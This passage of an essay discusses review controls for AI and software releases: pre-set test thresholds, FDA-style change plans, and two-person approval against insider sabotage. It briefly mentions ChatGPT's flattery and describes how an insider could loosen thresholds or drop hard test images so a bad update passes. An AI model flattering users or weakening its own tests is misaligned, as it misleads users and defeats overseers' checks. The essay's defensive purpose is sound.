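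AI tools are increasing the number of changes that need review. DORA's 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery but less stable releases. The report did not test whether review boards would help. If AI triples a team's output and reviewers have no extra time, each change gets a third as much review time as before.

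### Reviewing the limits instead of every change

The FDA is also an outside body, but under a change control plan it reviews the range of permitted changes and the tests in advance. The manufacturer then applies those tests to each update. DORA similarly recommends that software teams use automated tests and review by a colleague who knows the work. Both approaches can be fast because nobody unfamiliar with the work has to understand each change from scratch.

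Thresholds set in advance also make it harder to explain away a bad result. OpenAI released its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 despite a worse score on simulated conversations about self-harm, because a trial with real users looked fine. If OpenAI had agreed beforehand that a drop of more than two points would block the release, it would have had to explain the discrepancy before releasing the update. But the rule might have blocked a harmless update, since the simulated test could have been wrong.

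Thresholds can't catch a fault that no test measures, such as ChatGPT's flattery. Someone still needs the authority to stop a change that passes every test but looks wrong.

The case for outside review is stronger when failures are hard to reverse. Most software teams can restore the previous version in minutes, but a misplaced feeding tube that a device fails to flag may injure a patient before anyone notices. DORA's results therefore don't show that the FDA could safely stop reviewing devices.

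### A second reviewer against an insider

DORA measured ordinary failures, and its surveys could hardly have detected a benefit against attackers. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 500 fail, and one of those failures is sabotage. A control that stops only the sabotage lowers the failure rate from 5% to 4.99%, even though that one change might do more damage than the other 499 failures together.

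*Two-person review* requires someone other than the author to approve each change. DORA recommends that a teammate do this, which satisfies regulations that prohibit one person from controlling a change from start to finish. An honest reviewer may overlook a well-hidden backdoor, but an insider can no longer make an openly harmful change alone. The release software has to enforce the rule. xAI required reviews, but an employee was still able to change Grok's prompt without one.

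It also matters who picks the reviewer. Suppose an attacker controls one of a team's 20 accounts, and each of the other 19 has a 1% chance of also being compromised. If whoever submits a change can pick its reviewer, there is about a 17% chance that the attacker controls a second account that can approve it. If the system picks one reviewer at random, the chance falls to 1%, provided the attacker can't keep resubmitting until a compromised account is picked. The real risk is probably higher in both cases, because an attacker who tricks one employee has often tried the same trick on the rest.

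A bot that approves routine updates is a poor second reviewer, as the axios attack showed.

The second person should also approve changes to the tests, because an insider who can loosen a threshold or remove a few difficult images from the test set could get a bad update to pass. The FDA generally requires a new application when a manufacturer wants to alter an authorised plan. An AI company could copy this by letting a colleague approve each ordinary update within the hour and sending changes to the thresholds, test data or release rules to a slower outside review.

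A quick second approval would also reduce the need for an emergency path that skips review. DORA advises companies to make their normal process fast enough for emergencies. A company that follows this advice needs a second reviewer available at night and at weekends.
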